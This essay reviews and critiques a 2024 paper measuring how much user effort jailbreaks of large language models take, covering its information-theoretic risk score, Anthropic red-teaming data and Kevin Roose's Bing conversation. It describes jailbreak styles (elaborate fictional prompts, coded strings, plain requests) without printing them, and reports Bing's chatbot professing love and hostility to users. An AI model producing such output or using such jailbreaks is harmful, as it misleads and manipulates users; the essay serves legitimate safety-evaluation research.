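# John Burden's work on conversational complexity as a measure of risk in large language models

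## The question the paper asks and the ideas it draws on

Conversational complexity measures how much information a person has to supply before a large language model produces a particular output. John Burden, Manuel Cebrian and José Hernández-Orallo introduced it in 2024 as a way to assess risk. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building weapons, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what it should have refused.

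In *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, Burden, Cebrian and Hernández-Orallo (2024) ask how much work a jailbreak takes, not just whether one exists, which is easy to establish. They start by comparing the journalist Kevin Roose's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which produced disturbing replies only after a long run of probing questions, with some early jailbreaks that needed little more than one innocent-sounding request. The safeguards failed in both cases, but far more people are capable of making the innocent-sounding request, and some of them might do so with no bad intent.

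A short prompt can still take a lot of effort to devise. Burden and colleagues imagine three conversations that all end in the same dangerous instructions. In the first, the user writes a long, elaborate prompt that takes some creativity and planning. In the second, the user enters a very short string that looks like gibberish and that few people could devise without special knowledge or tools. In the third, the user types a couple of plain sentences. These worry Burden and colleagues most, even though the gibberish is shorter, because anyone could type them. They therefore propose measuring both conversational length, the total length of what the user says, and conversational complexity, roughly the amount of information in it.

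### The authors and the paper's history

Burden, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, works on evaluating AI systems. In *Meet the Researcher* (2020), an interview for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Burden described looking for relationships between a system's capability, the range of tasks it can handle, and its safety.

Cebrian, of the Spanish National Research Council, brought experience with compression as a measuring tool. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005) had shown how to measure the distance between two files by compressing them separately and then together. If the pair takes up hardly more room than one file alone, the two have much in common. In his doctoral thesis, *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification*, Cebrián Ramos (2007) found that this distance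 stands up well to noise in the files and examined how the choice of compressor affects it. Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega de la Puente showed that common compressors give skewed distances when the files are larger than the stretch of data the compressor can look at once. Language models have a similar limit, which also applies when they are used as compressors.

Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, had been using algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions, to design intelligence tests since the late 1990s. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a test for humans, animals and machines that averages a subject's performance over many environments. They built on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. Burden and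 colleagues' risk score has much the same form, with conversations replacing environments and harm replacing success.

The three posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in September 2024 and a third version that November. The journal *EPJ Data Science* received it on 24 February 2025, accepted it on 2 October and put it online on 5 November as *Conversational complexity for assessing risk in large language models* (2025). The published abstract matches the third preprint version's word for word, including a misspelling of "watershed", and the published paper's keywords still include the risk score.

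### Red teaming and the attack success rate

Developers look for failures of this kind by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study of red teaming, describes a grassroots movement that took off in late 2022, when chat interfaces made it possible to attack a model in ordinary language. Although the tools are cheap, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out in discussing chatbots and mental health that human labour is expensive. Developers have responded with automated red teaming, in which one model probes another.

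Researchers usually report the outcome as the attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in harmful output. The rate is easy to compute, and easy to compare across models if they are all tested on the same prompts. But once developers train on those prompts, a low rate may show only that the model has learned them.

Burden and colleagues criticise red-teaming evaluations for being mostly qualitative. They add that some approaches look at single prompts and ignore conversations, while others identify the harmful conversation but do not analyse how easily someone would find it. The first criticism is overstated. Attack success rate, a term they never use, is a quantitative measure, and the red-teaming data on which they test their own measures, from the AI company Anthropic, includes a numerical harmlessness score for every conversation.

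The point about ease is much better. Suppose two models each fail on 50 of the same 1,000 attempts. One fails only on long, ingenious prompts that took an expert an afternoon to write. The other fails on 50 short questions that a teenager might ask. Both have a failure rate of 5%, but few people would call them equally safe to release. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at the prompts that made each model fail.

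Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, also object to the state of safety evaluation, arguing that fixed sequences of attack prompts give no statistical guarantees and do not scale to the vast space of possible conversations. They keep the idea of a success probability and bound it for whole distributions of conversations, but they do not consider how much effort each conversation takes from the user.

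### The risk one would like to compute

Ideally an evaluator would skip all such proxies and calculate the expected harm from releasing a model. Burden and colleagues write this down for a model M as a sum:

$$\operatorname{Risk}(M) = \sum_{U,C,o} P(U)\cdot P(C\mid U,M)\cdot P(o\mid C,U,M)\cdot \operatorname{Harm}(o)$$

U is a type of user, C is a conversation and o is an output. P(U) is the probability that a user is of that type; the authors mainly have in mind users who seek harm. P(C | U, M) is the probability that a user of that type has conversation C with model M. It depends on the model because people react to the replies they get. P(o | C, U, M) is the probability that the model then gives output o, and Harm(o) is a score for how bad that output is. Multiplying the four gives the contribution of one combination of user type, conversation and output, and the sum runs over all combinations.

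Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of users are malicious and 99% are ordinary, and that the only dangerous conversation leads to a harmful output one time in ten, with a harm score of 8. If half of the malicious users have that conversation, they contribute 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.004 to the risk. If one ordinary user in a thousand reaches it by accident, ordinary users contribute 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 8, or about 0.0008. Malicious users then account for about five-sixths of the risk. Now suppose the conversation becomes simpler. It takes less effort, which raises P(C | U, M) for ordinary users, and one in a hundred now reaches it by accident. Their contribution rises to about 0.008, twice that of the malicious users, although the conversation still leads to a harmful output one time in ten.

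Burden and colleagues give four reasons why nobody can compute this sum in practice. First, the space of users, conversations, outputs and harms is vast and partly undefined, and people who seek no harm may cause it anyway. Second, representative data for each distribution is hard to get and may be biased. Third, the terms depend on one another in complicated ways that can change over time. For example, a jailbreak that spreads on social media changes what users type within days. Fourth, they say the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible conversations and outputs.

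That last reason needs correcting. The time it takes to add up a sum grows only in proportion to the number of terms, but the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces, there are about 6 × 10^44 different messages of ten pieces. One can still estimate an enormous sum from a random sample of its terms, much as a pollster estimates a vote. But this requires a distribution to sample from, and nobody has the data on how often people of each type say what to a given model. Burden and colleagues conclude that analysing the effort in a conversation may be a more workable way to assess its risk, and for that they need a unit of effort.

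### Kolmogorov complexity

They take the unit from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that makes a given reference machine output that text. For example, a text consisting of "ab" repeated 500 times has 1,000 characters, which take up 8,000 bits at eight bits per character. If the reference machine runs Python, the program `print('ab'*500)` outputs the same text with only 15 characters, or 120 bits, so the text's Kolmogorov complexity is at most 120 bits.

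By contrast, when a text is a thousand letters drawn at random from the alphabet, the shortest program nearly always amounts to a list of the letters. There are about 2^4700 such texts but fewer than 2^4690 programs shorter than 4,690 bits, so fewer than one text in a thousand can have a program that saves even ten bits or so over listing them.

The definition has a conditional form, which matters for dialogue because people refer back to what has already come up. The complexity of a text x given another text y is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. If x is an exact repeat of y, the program `print(y)` is enough, and it takes 64 bits however long y is. Similarly, "What is its population?" adds little complexity to a conversation about Paris, whereas someone asking the same question without that context would have to name the city.

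No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that outputs a text, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running without producing output, and no general method can determine whether such programs will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem. In practice, people use an upper bound, which they get by compressing the text with ordinary software and measuring the size of the result. This works because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that outputs the text.

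The other difficulty is that a text's complexity depends on the choice of reference machine. Switching from one general-purpose machine to another changes the complexity of any text by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible for a long text but can dominate the result for a message of a dozen words. Burden and colleagues make use of this dependence by taking the user as the reference machine. A distinction from linguistics shows how large a step this is. *Is Word Order Responsive to Morphology?*, a study of five European languages, separates absolute complexity, the length of the shortest description regardless of who is speaking, from relative complexity, the effort or difficulty for a particular language user. Kolmogorov complexity in its standard form is absolute, while the effort of eliciting harm is relative. With the user as the machine, the definition is supposed to cover both.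 Because one cannot run programs on a person and measure their length, Burden and colleagues use a language model as a stand-in for the user.

### Code length from probability

A language model is suitable because it assigns probabilities to texts, and a text with probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. Suppose a weather station reports sun half of the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. It could use two bits for every report, but giving common reports shorter codes than rare ones reduces the average to 1.75 bits. The station can use 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. These codes have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which are exactly −log₂ of the four probabilities.

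A language model extends this to sentences, because at every point it assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which is a word or piece of a word). If a model gives the four words of "What time is it" the probabilities 1/16, 1/32, 1/2 and 1/2, the words take 4, 5, 1 and 1 bits, or 11 in total. The bits add up because the probabilities multiply, which gives the whole sentence a probability of 1/2,048. If "time" were replaced with "thyme", to which the model might give a probability of one in a million, the total would rise to about 26 bits, even though the sentence would be only one letter longer.

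Burden and colleagues appeal to arithmetic coding, which turns such probabilities into a code. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first words in proportion to their probabilities. It then divides the chosen word's interval among all possible second words in the same way, and so on. The sentence ends up with an interval as wide as its probability, and picking out an interval of width 1/2,048 takes about 11 binary digits. A receiver with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the words. The overhead is at most two bits for the entire message, however long it is.

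A language model is thus also a compressor, and its code length gives an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, but only for a machine that already has the model built in. On a bare computer, one would have to add the length of the model itself, which would be far greater than that of any conversation. LLaMA-2 7B, the model that Burden and his co-authors mainly use, has seven billion parameters. They want a built-in model in any case, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing should give short codes to what people find natural to say and long codes to gibberish.

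A message's length in bits can also be converted back into a probability. Someone typing at random according to the model's probabilities would produce a particular 11-bit message about once in 2,048 tries and a particular 26-bit message about once in 67 million. The bit count is in effect a guess at P(C | U, M), how often users would say such a thing, for which nobody has data. The guess is based on text in general rather than on the habits of people who want to misuse a model. For example, a person who finds a cryptic string on a forum can paste it in a second, however many bits it has.

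## How length and complexity are defined, estimated and turned into a risk score

### Length, complexity and their minimums

Burden and colleagues define a conversation C as a sequence of alternating messages that the user begins:

$$C = \langle u_1, m_1, u_2, m_2, \ldots, u_n, m_n \rangle$$

Here u_i is the user's i-th message and m_i is the model's reply to it. The history h_i is everything up to and including the i-th reply, and Č stands for the user's messages alone. Conversational length (CL) is the total length of those messages:

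$$CL(\check{C}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(u_i)$$

In the paper's example, a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and, after the model names Paris, "What is its population?" The questions have 30 and 23 characters. Conversational length (CL) counts only the user's messages, so at eight bits per character it is 53 × 8 = 424 bits.

Conversational complexity (CC) adds up the Kolmogorov complexity of each message given the history, with the user U as the reference machine:

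$$CC(\check{C}) = K_U(u_1) + K_U(u_2 \mid h_1) + \cdots + K_U(u_n \mid h_{n-1})$$

Burden and colleagues treat this sum as equal to K_U(Č), the complexity of the user's messages alone. This is not quite right when users reuse text from the model's replies. Pasting a long reply back to the model adds almost nothing to the sum, because the reply is already in the history, but a program that outputs only the user's messages would have to encode the reply itself. The sum is a better measure of the user's effort, and it is also what Burden and colleagues go on to estimate.

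To assess a model M, they look for the easiest conversation that ends in a given output o. Minimum conversational length (MCL) and minimum conversational complexity (MCC) are

$$MCL(o) = \min_{C \in \mathcal{C}_M}\{CL(\check{C}) : M(C) = o\}, \qquad MCC(o) = \min_{C \in \mathcal{C}_M}\{CC(\check{C}) : M(C) = o\}$$

where 𝒞_M is the set of all possible conversations with M, and M(C) is the model's final output. Because dangerous information can arrive in pieces, they also let o stand for a series of replies that are harmful when put together.

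MCL treats the model as the computer and the user's words as the program. The length of the shortest input that makes M output o is the Kolmogorov complexity of o with M as the reference machine. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) uses the same quantity, restricted to a single prompt, to measure memorisation. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long text exactly, the model has probably memorised the text.

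In CC, the user plays the role of the machine, and the program is the shortest description that would lead this user to type those words. MCC therefore involves two machines in sequence. The user turns a description into a conversation, and the model turns that conversation into an output.

### Whether the minimums are computable

Burden and colleagues state that both minimums are incomputable because of the halting problem. For MCL, this is wrong if the model has a limited context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and limited reply length. Such a model always stops, so an evaluator could try every possible conversation in order of length until one produced o. This search is finite, though far too long to finish in practice. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) point out that a limited vocabulary and window make all of a model's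 possible inputs and outputs enumerable. With T tokens in the vocabulary and K in the window, there are about T^K of them. For GPT-3, they put the number of possible steps from one sequence to the next at about 10^9632.

The answer can change when a conversation outgrows the window. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) compare several ways of handling this. A system that replaces older text with a summary uses constant memory. One that slides its window along the text and appends each new token needs memory proportional to the input. In both cases, a run that goes on long enough must return to an earlier state, and an evaluator can detect the loop. But a system that can call a general programming tool is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation.

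Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved that a Llama 4 model can perform universal computation even without tools, if its outputs can be stored in unlimited memory. They found a system prompt under which the model correctly executes all 1,857 rules of a universal computing system. The halting problem therefore applies to such systems in theory, though real ones run out of time or memory.

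MCC contains a Kolmogorov complexity, which is incomputable on a general-purpose machine. Using a language model as the machine also removes this obstacle. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) shows that the shortest program that makes a model output a given text is less than two bits longer than −log₂ of the text's probability, and that one can compute it efficiently from the model's token probabilities. The only remaining obstacle to computing MCC is the size of the search.

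In practice, red-teamers know only the conversations they have found. Each successful one gives an upper bound on the MCC, and the next tester may find a simpler one. A high measured MCC can therefore mean that the model is hard to misuse or that testers haven't searched thoroughly.

### More than one possible reply

The condition M(C) = o assumes that the user's words lead to one fixed output, but chatbots usually sample their replies, so the same words may get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. If the condition instead counted every possible output, MCL would be a single letter for nearly everything. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every token some probability, so a one-letter message could in principle lead to almost any text.

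One could make the model always choose the most probable token, or treat a reply as a function of the prompt and a random seed, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) does. For safety testing, a threshold is more useful, such as requiring the output to appear in at least half of all attempts. This would bring back the success probability, which the full risk sum includes and which Wang and colleagues bound directly. The threshold should not be too high, because users can ask again. A prompt that works one time in twenty has a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty attempts.

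### Estimating complexity from token probabilities

To estimate CC, Burden and colleagues replace the user with a reference language model L and add up the code lengths of the user's tokens:

$$CC(\check{C}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{|u_i|} -\log_2 p_L(t_{ij} \mid h_{i-1},\, u_{i,<j})$$

Here t_ij is the j-th token of the user's i-th message, and u_{i,<j} is the part of that message before it. The evaluator runs the reference model over the transcript, records the probability the model assigned to each of the user's tokens, converts each probability to bits and adds up the bits.

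Suppose the seven tokens of "What is the capital of France?" take 6, 2, 2, 7, 1, 4 and 1 bits to encode, or 23 in total. The five tokens of "What is its population?" might then take 3, 1, 3, 2 and 1 bits, or 10 in total. The conversation would have a CC of 33 bits and a CL of 424 bits.

The formula omits a term that Pass includes, the probability that the text ends after its last token. Without it, the estimate measures how likely a message is to begin with certain words, not how likely it is to consist of only those words. For a complete question, the difference may be only a bit or two. But the probabilities of "What", "What is" and "What is its" each include those of all longer messages that start the same way, so the probabilities of all possible messages add up to more than 1.

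It is also not entirely clear that the calculation leaves out the model's replies. In an appendix, Burden and colleagues say they fed each user message and its reply to the reference model together, because their software reported slightly different probabilities for the same words when more text followed. They then calculated log probabilities for both parts, "accumulating the Conversational Complexity for the entire conversation", which, read literally, could mean that the replies count.

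The reported figures suggest that only the user's messages count, not the chatbot's replies. One two-message conversation has a length of 504 bits, which is exactly the 63 characters the user typed, at 8 bits each. Another conversation, a request of a few words followed by a long reply, scores less than 44 bits, though the reply alone would have needed far more. If replies counted, a chatbot could raise its own score by writing longer ones.

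A second appendix offers a method that needs no language model. One compresses the history with ordinary software, compresses it again with the new message added, and takes the difference in size:

$$CC(u_i \mid h_{i-1}) \approx |Z(h_{i-1}u_i)| - |Z(h_{i-1})|$$

|Z(x)| is the length in bits of the compressed version of text x. Compressing text takes little compute and works in any language, but the compressor has no built-in information about what people tend to say. It saves space mainly by finding repetition, and a short request contains hardly any.

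### Three ways of asking for the same thing

Burden and colleagues apply these estimates to their three imagined conversations. The table gives their results in bits.

| Estimate | Long fictional prompt | Short coded prompt | Plain two-step request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed length | 2,224 | 128 | 504 |
| zlib, a standard compressor | 1,480 | 128 | 408 |
| GPT-2 | 354 | 108 | 103 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 313 | 115 | 100 |
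| LLaMA-2 7B | 352 | 134 | 115 |

All three language models give the plain request the lowest complexity, as the authors want. The coded prompt is the shortest, and zlib also rates it the simplest because zlib does not distinguish ordinary sentences from gibberish.

The risk score weights each conversation by 2^−CC, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Under LLaMA-2, the plain request is 19 bits simpler than the coded prompt and gets about 524,000 times the weight. The difference is 15 bits under GPT-3, for a ratio of about 33,000, and 5 bits under GPT-2, for a ratio of 32. Under zlib, the coded prompt is instead 280 bits simpler and gets about 10^84 times the weight of the plain request.

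Burden and colleagues report that limited pilot tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 gave results similar to LLaMA-2's, which they take as a sign of some robustness. In this example, the order stays the same across language models, but the ratios vary. LLaMA-2 assigns the coded prompt 134 bits, more than the 128 needed to write it out at eight bits per character. Using 128 bits instead would reduce the ratio from 524,000 to about 8,000.

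CC doesn't separate the information that specifies what the user wants from the information needed to get past the safeguards. Many of the bits in all three conversations specify the request, but a person who already wants dangerous instructions does not pick the topic at random from everything people write about. To isolate the effort of getting past the safeguards, one could compare the successful conversation with the most direct request for the same thing, which the model refuses.

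### The universal risk function

Burden and colleagues turn complexity into a risk score by replacing the part of the full risk sum that nobody can measure, the probability that users of each type will have a given conversation. In its place they put 2^−CC. They also fold the output and its harm into a single harm score for the conversation:

$$\operatorname{Risk}(U, M) = \sum_{C} \operatorname{Harm}(C)\, 2^{-CC(\check{C})}$$

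The sum runs over all possible conversations between user U and model M. A conversation with a harm score of 8 and a CC of 30 bits counts as much as one with a harm score of 1 and a CC of 27 bits.

Putting the estimate of CC into this formula shows what the weight is. The exponent is a sum of logarithms, so the weight becomes a product of probabilities:

$$2^{-CC(\check{C})} \approx 2^{\sum_i \log_2 p_L(u_i \mid h_{i-1})} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_L(u_i \mid h_{i-1})$$

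This is the probability that the reference model would produce those words if it took the user's role and received the same replies. The estimated score is therefore roughly the harm expected if LLaMA-2 replaced the chatbot's users.

The score relies on probabilities of what users intend and do, which it takes from LLaMA-2, although Burden and colleagues present it as a way to quantify risk without such hard-to-estimate probabilities. The formula has a U for the user, but it uses the same reference model for a curious teenager, a chemist and a professional criminal. The product also leaves out the probability of the replies. If a user's words could lead to ten different harmful replies, the sum would count the full weight of those words ten times.

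Burden and colleagues then simplify the sum to its largest weight, 2^−MCC, times the harm of the simplest harmful conversation. They argue that this term dominates because the weights fall so fast. The weights do fall exponentially, but the number of possible conversations can also grow exponentially, since a longer request has more paraphrases. If the simplest harmful conversation takes 40 bits and a million equally harmful ones take 55 bits each, the million together add about 30 times as much to the sum. In one of the authors' four samples, the simplest conversation accounts for less than a quarter of the total.

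### Whether the score is conservative

The weights are based on the assumption that the probability of a message falls exponentially with its complexity. In a third appendix, Burden and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not behave this way, and that some deliberately write complicated prompts to test a model or get around its safeguards. The score may therefore understate the risk from complex inputs and overstate the risk from simple ones.

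They nevertheless call the score a conservative upper bound on the true risk, on the strength of a result by the mathematician Leonid Levin. For any probability distribution P that a program can calculate, there is a constant c such that every text x satisfies

$$P(x) \le c \cdot 2^{-K(x)}$$

If P describes what users really type, multiplying both sides by the harm and summing over all conversations gives an expected harm of at most c times the universal risk function.

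The trouble is the constant. An inequality in Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, shows where it comes from. Up to a small term,

$$K(x) \le -\log_2 P(x) + K(P)$$

because one way to describe x is to describe the distribution P first and then encode x with it. Rearranging gives a constant of about 2^K(P), where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that calculates how likely users are to type each possible text. Nobody knows this length, but a program that captures how people talk to chatbots would hardly be short. At 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of code, c would already be about 10^301.

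Burden and colleagues report a highest score of about 10^−13, with every harmful conversation counted as 1. If harm cannot exceed 1, a bound above 1 is uninformative. At this score, the bound stays below 1 only if the whole program for user behaviour fits into 43 bits, or about five characters. Comparing two models and ignoring the constant they share does not help either, because a lower upper bound does not imply a lower risk.

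The estimated risk score also tends to be too low, whereas a conservative bound should err on the high side. Levin's result applies to true Kolmogorov complexity, which a language model's code length can exceed by any amount but can fall below only by a limited constant. Longer codes mean smaller weights, so overestimating complexity lowers the score. Wan and Mei prove the corresponding statement for a universal distribution, which weights texts by the programs that produce them. The weights in their approximation, which they build from a language model's code lengths, never exceed the true ones.

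### Prompts that users copy

The clearest failure is with prompts that are hard to invent but easy to copy. LLaMA-2 assigns the short coded prompt 134 bits, so its weight is about 5 × 10^−41. If the prompt works and somebody posts it on a popular forum, perhaps one user in a million will paste it into a chatbot, which would make its actual probability about 2 × 10^34 times its weight.

Levin's inequality still holds in this case, but only because the constant c is large enough to make up the difference. Describing a population in which a particular string is popular in effect requires describing the string, so the more complex the popular prompt is, the longer the description of the population and the larger c must be.

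The definition of CC could account for copied prompts if the user's background knowledge included the forum. Choosing one entry from a list of 1,000 known prompts takes only about 10 bits, however strange the entries look. An evaluator could approximate this by putting such a list in the reference model's context before the conversation. The score would then rise whenever someone published a new working prompt, even though the chatbot had not changed, which seems right for a measure of risk.

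The score could mislead developers about what to fix first. Burden and colleagues suggest using complexity and potential harm to decide which weaknesses to patch. The present weights would rank a plain request that nobody has yet tried far ahead of a coded prompt that thousands of people are already sharing. To correct the order, developers would need to know how widely each prompt has spread, but the score was meant to work without that sort of data on user behaviour.

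## What the measures showed on recorded conversations

### Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing

Burden and colleagues first tried their measure on the conversation that opens their paper. On Valentine's Day 2023, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose spent about two hours talking to Bing's chatbot, also called Sydney. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had started the conversation after seeing screenshots of other people testing the chatbot's limits. The transcript is about 10,000 words long. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot kept saying it loved Roose and told him that his spouse did not.

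Burden and colleagues ran LLaMA-2 7B over the transcript and calculated the CC of each of Roose's messages, given the conversation so far. Early questions such as "What stresses you out?" scored low. The score jumped when Roose brought up a "shadow self", a hidden dark side of the personality, and again when he asked Sydney to embrace its shadow self and to imagine destructive acts. It stayed fairly high from then on, except for brief drops when he changed the subject from Sydney's declarations of love or asked the chatbot to go back to searching the web.

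Burden and colleagues interpret the peaks as reflecting the effort of crafting questions that get past the safeguards. A simpler explanation is that Roose's messages got longer. The CC of a message is a total number of bits, so long messages usually score higher than short ones. "What stresses you out?" has four words, while their example of a high-complexity question has more than twenty. Dividing each score by the number of words would show whether the later questions were also less predictable per word, but Burden and colleagues do not report this.

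Burden and his coauthors also connect some peaks to Sydney's emotional outbursts, which they say LLaMA-2 would be unlikely to write. But their definition excludes the chatbot's words, so a peak at that point should come from Roose's message, perhaps because he had a lot to say in response.

LLaMA-2 also had only part of the conversation as context at any time. Burden and colleagues limited it to 2,000 tokens, although it can handle 4,096, and dropped the oldest turns to make room. Since 10,000 words make roughly 13,000 tokens, the model usually had less than a sixth of the transcript. This seems more likely to raise the estimated complexity of long conversations than to lower it, because text is usually harder to predict with less context. For example, if Roose returned to a topic from an hour earlier, LLaMA-2 would have treated it as new. Burden and colleagues, however, warn that the limit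 may lead them to underestimate the complexity of long conversations.

Even a perfect curve for this one conversation would show little without others to compare it with. Two hours of harmless talk about philosophy might produce the same peaks. The conversation also gives only an upper bound on the MCC, and probably a loose one, since Roose was not trying to be brief. Bing gave some hostile replies after far less prompting. Fortune reported that earlier that week it had insisted to testers that the year was 2022, and had told them to change their attitude when they corrected it.

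Microsoft blamed the length of conversations. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes a company blog post saying that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session in *The new Bing & Edge*. By this explanation, a user could derail the chatbot just by asking enough simple questions. Roose's conversation is not enough to test this explanation, because his questions became more complex as the conversation got longer.

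### Anthropic's red-teaming data

For a larger test, Burden and colleagues used a public collection of attacks on Anthropic's early models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. The attempts took place between November 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so every attack had two chances per turn to succeed.

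The workers did not know which of four types of model they were talking to:

- The plain models had no safety training, only a sample conversation that showed them how to act as an assistant.
- The context distillation models had 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, or training to behave as if they had seen them.
- The RLHF models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which here meant training them to write replies that another model rated as harmless.
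- The rejection sampling models wrote 16 replies each time and showed the worker only the two that this rating model considered least harmful.

The rating model also gave every conversation a harmlessness score. Burden and colleagues ranked the conversations by this score and compared the lowest fifth, which they call harmful, with the highest fifth, which they call harmless. Each group had about 7,800 conversations. Median length and complexity were slightly higher in the harmful group, which also had more very high values, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

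About 80% of the harmful conversations came from context distillation models, while 78% of the harmless ones came from RLHF and rejection sampling models, so the comparison is partly between models. But Burden and colleagues found the same tendency within each model type, most clearly for the plain models, so the mix of models cannot fully explain it.

In a sample of 5,000 conversations, half from each group, CC and CL had a correlation of 0.949, so length alone accounts for about 90% of the variation in complexity (0.949² ≈ 0.90). The crowdworkers mostly wrote ordinary English, in which each extra word adds a similar number of bits. CC was introduced to distinguish a short plain request from a short string of gibberish, a difference that hardly comes up in such data.

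### How the harm score favours short conversations

Ganguli and colleagues scored each of the assistant's replies separately and used the lowest score for the whole conversation, as the dataset's documentation confirms. A longer conversation has more replies, and so more chances for one of them to get a low score.

Suppose each reply has a 10% chance of being bad enough to put the conversation in the harmful group. If the chances are independent, a conversation with four replies has a 34% chance of ending up there, compared with 10% for a conversation with one. The effect on the harmless group can be even larger, because every reply has to score well. If each reply has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that a conversation qualifies falls from 50% with one reply to 6% with four. Replies within a conversation tend to resemble one another, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it is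 in the direction that Burden and colleagues report.

Ganguli and colleagues say that using the average instead of the minimum made no significant difference to their results. But those results concern model types and sizes, not conversation length. Comparing only conversations with the same number of turns would remove most of the problem, but Burden and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

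The scores are noisy. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and judged how well each attack had succeeded, their agreement with one another and with the original crowdworker was only 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Predicting harm from length and complexity

Burden and colleagues also tested whether CC and CL can predict which group a conversation belongs to. For each type of model, they trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on part of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating through 20 such splits.

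They report two measures, AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen harmful conversation a higher risk than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the outcome, which is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one. For example, predicting 80% for a harmful conversation gives a squared difference of 0.2² = 0.04. Lower scores are better. The baseline gives every conversation the same probability, the overall share of harmful ones.

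| Model type | AUROC | Brier score | Baseline Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.818 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
| Context distillation | 0.737 | 0.115 | 0.149 |
| RLHF | 0.622 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.455 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The predictions clearly beat the baseline for the first two types. For RLHF and rejection sampling, Burden and colleagues describe the improvements as "less pronounced", but both Brier scores are worse than the baseline, and the AUROC for rejection sampling is below chance. The program had only 22 harmful rejection-sampling conversations to learn from.

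Even the better results come from an easy version of the task. The baseline scores match the shares of harmful conversations in the top and bottom fifths alone, so the test left out the middle 60%. A company monitoring its chatbot would have to handle those borderline cases too. Burden and colleagues also do not report how well length performs on its own, so it is unclear what complexity adds.

Burden and his co-authors suggest using the measures to "cast a wide net" and then filtering out false alarms. At an AUROC of 0.622, a threshold low enough to flag most harmful conversations would also flag a large share of the harmless ones. A monitor that flags high CC would also miss harmful conversations with low CC, which their risk score treats as the most serious.

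A high average CC among harmful conversations does not mean that a model is hard to misuse. Suppose that a model has produced 100 harmful conversations of 500 bits each and one of 40 bits. The average is about 495 bits, so high complexity may well help to distinguish harmful conversations from shorter harmless ones. But the model's MCC is at most 40 bits, and that one easy conversation makes it vulnerable.

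### The simplest harmful conversations

For each type of model, Burden and colleagues used the lowest CC among the harmful conversations as an estimate of the MCC. The table combines their results with the number of attempts from Ganguli and colleagues. The last two columns are derived from the published figures. The first is the chance that a sample of that size contains at least one very simple conversation, if one harmful conversation in 1,000 is very simple. The second is the share of the risk score that comes from the simplest conversation.

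| Model type | Attempts | Harmful conversations | Lowest CC, in bits | Chance of a 1-in-1,000 case | Share of risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,152 | 1,401 | 43.7 | 75% | 61% |
| Context distillation | 21,957 | 6,211 | 52.5 | 99.8% | 23% |
| RLHF | 7,871 | 158 | 56.8 | 15% | 93% |
| Rejection sampling | 3,981 | 22 | 73.5 | 2% | 69% |

The order is plausible, with the plain models the easiest to misuse and the rejection sampling models the hardest. But the minimum of a sample tends to fall as the sample grows, and these samples range from 22 to 6,211 harmful conversations. The RLHF minimum is only 4.3 bits above the context distillation minimum, although its sample is about one-fortieth the size. With a sample as large, the RLHF models might well have had the lower minimum.

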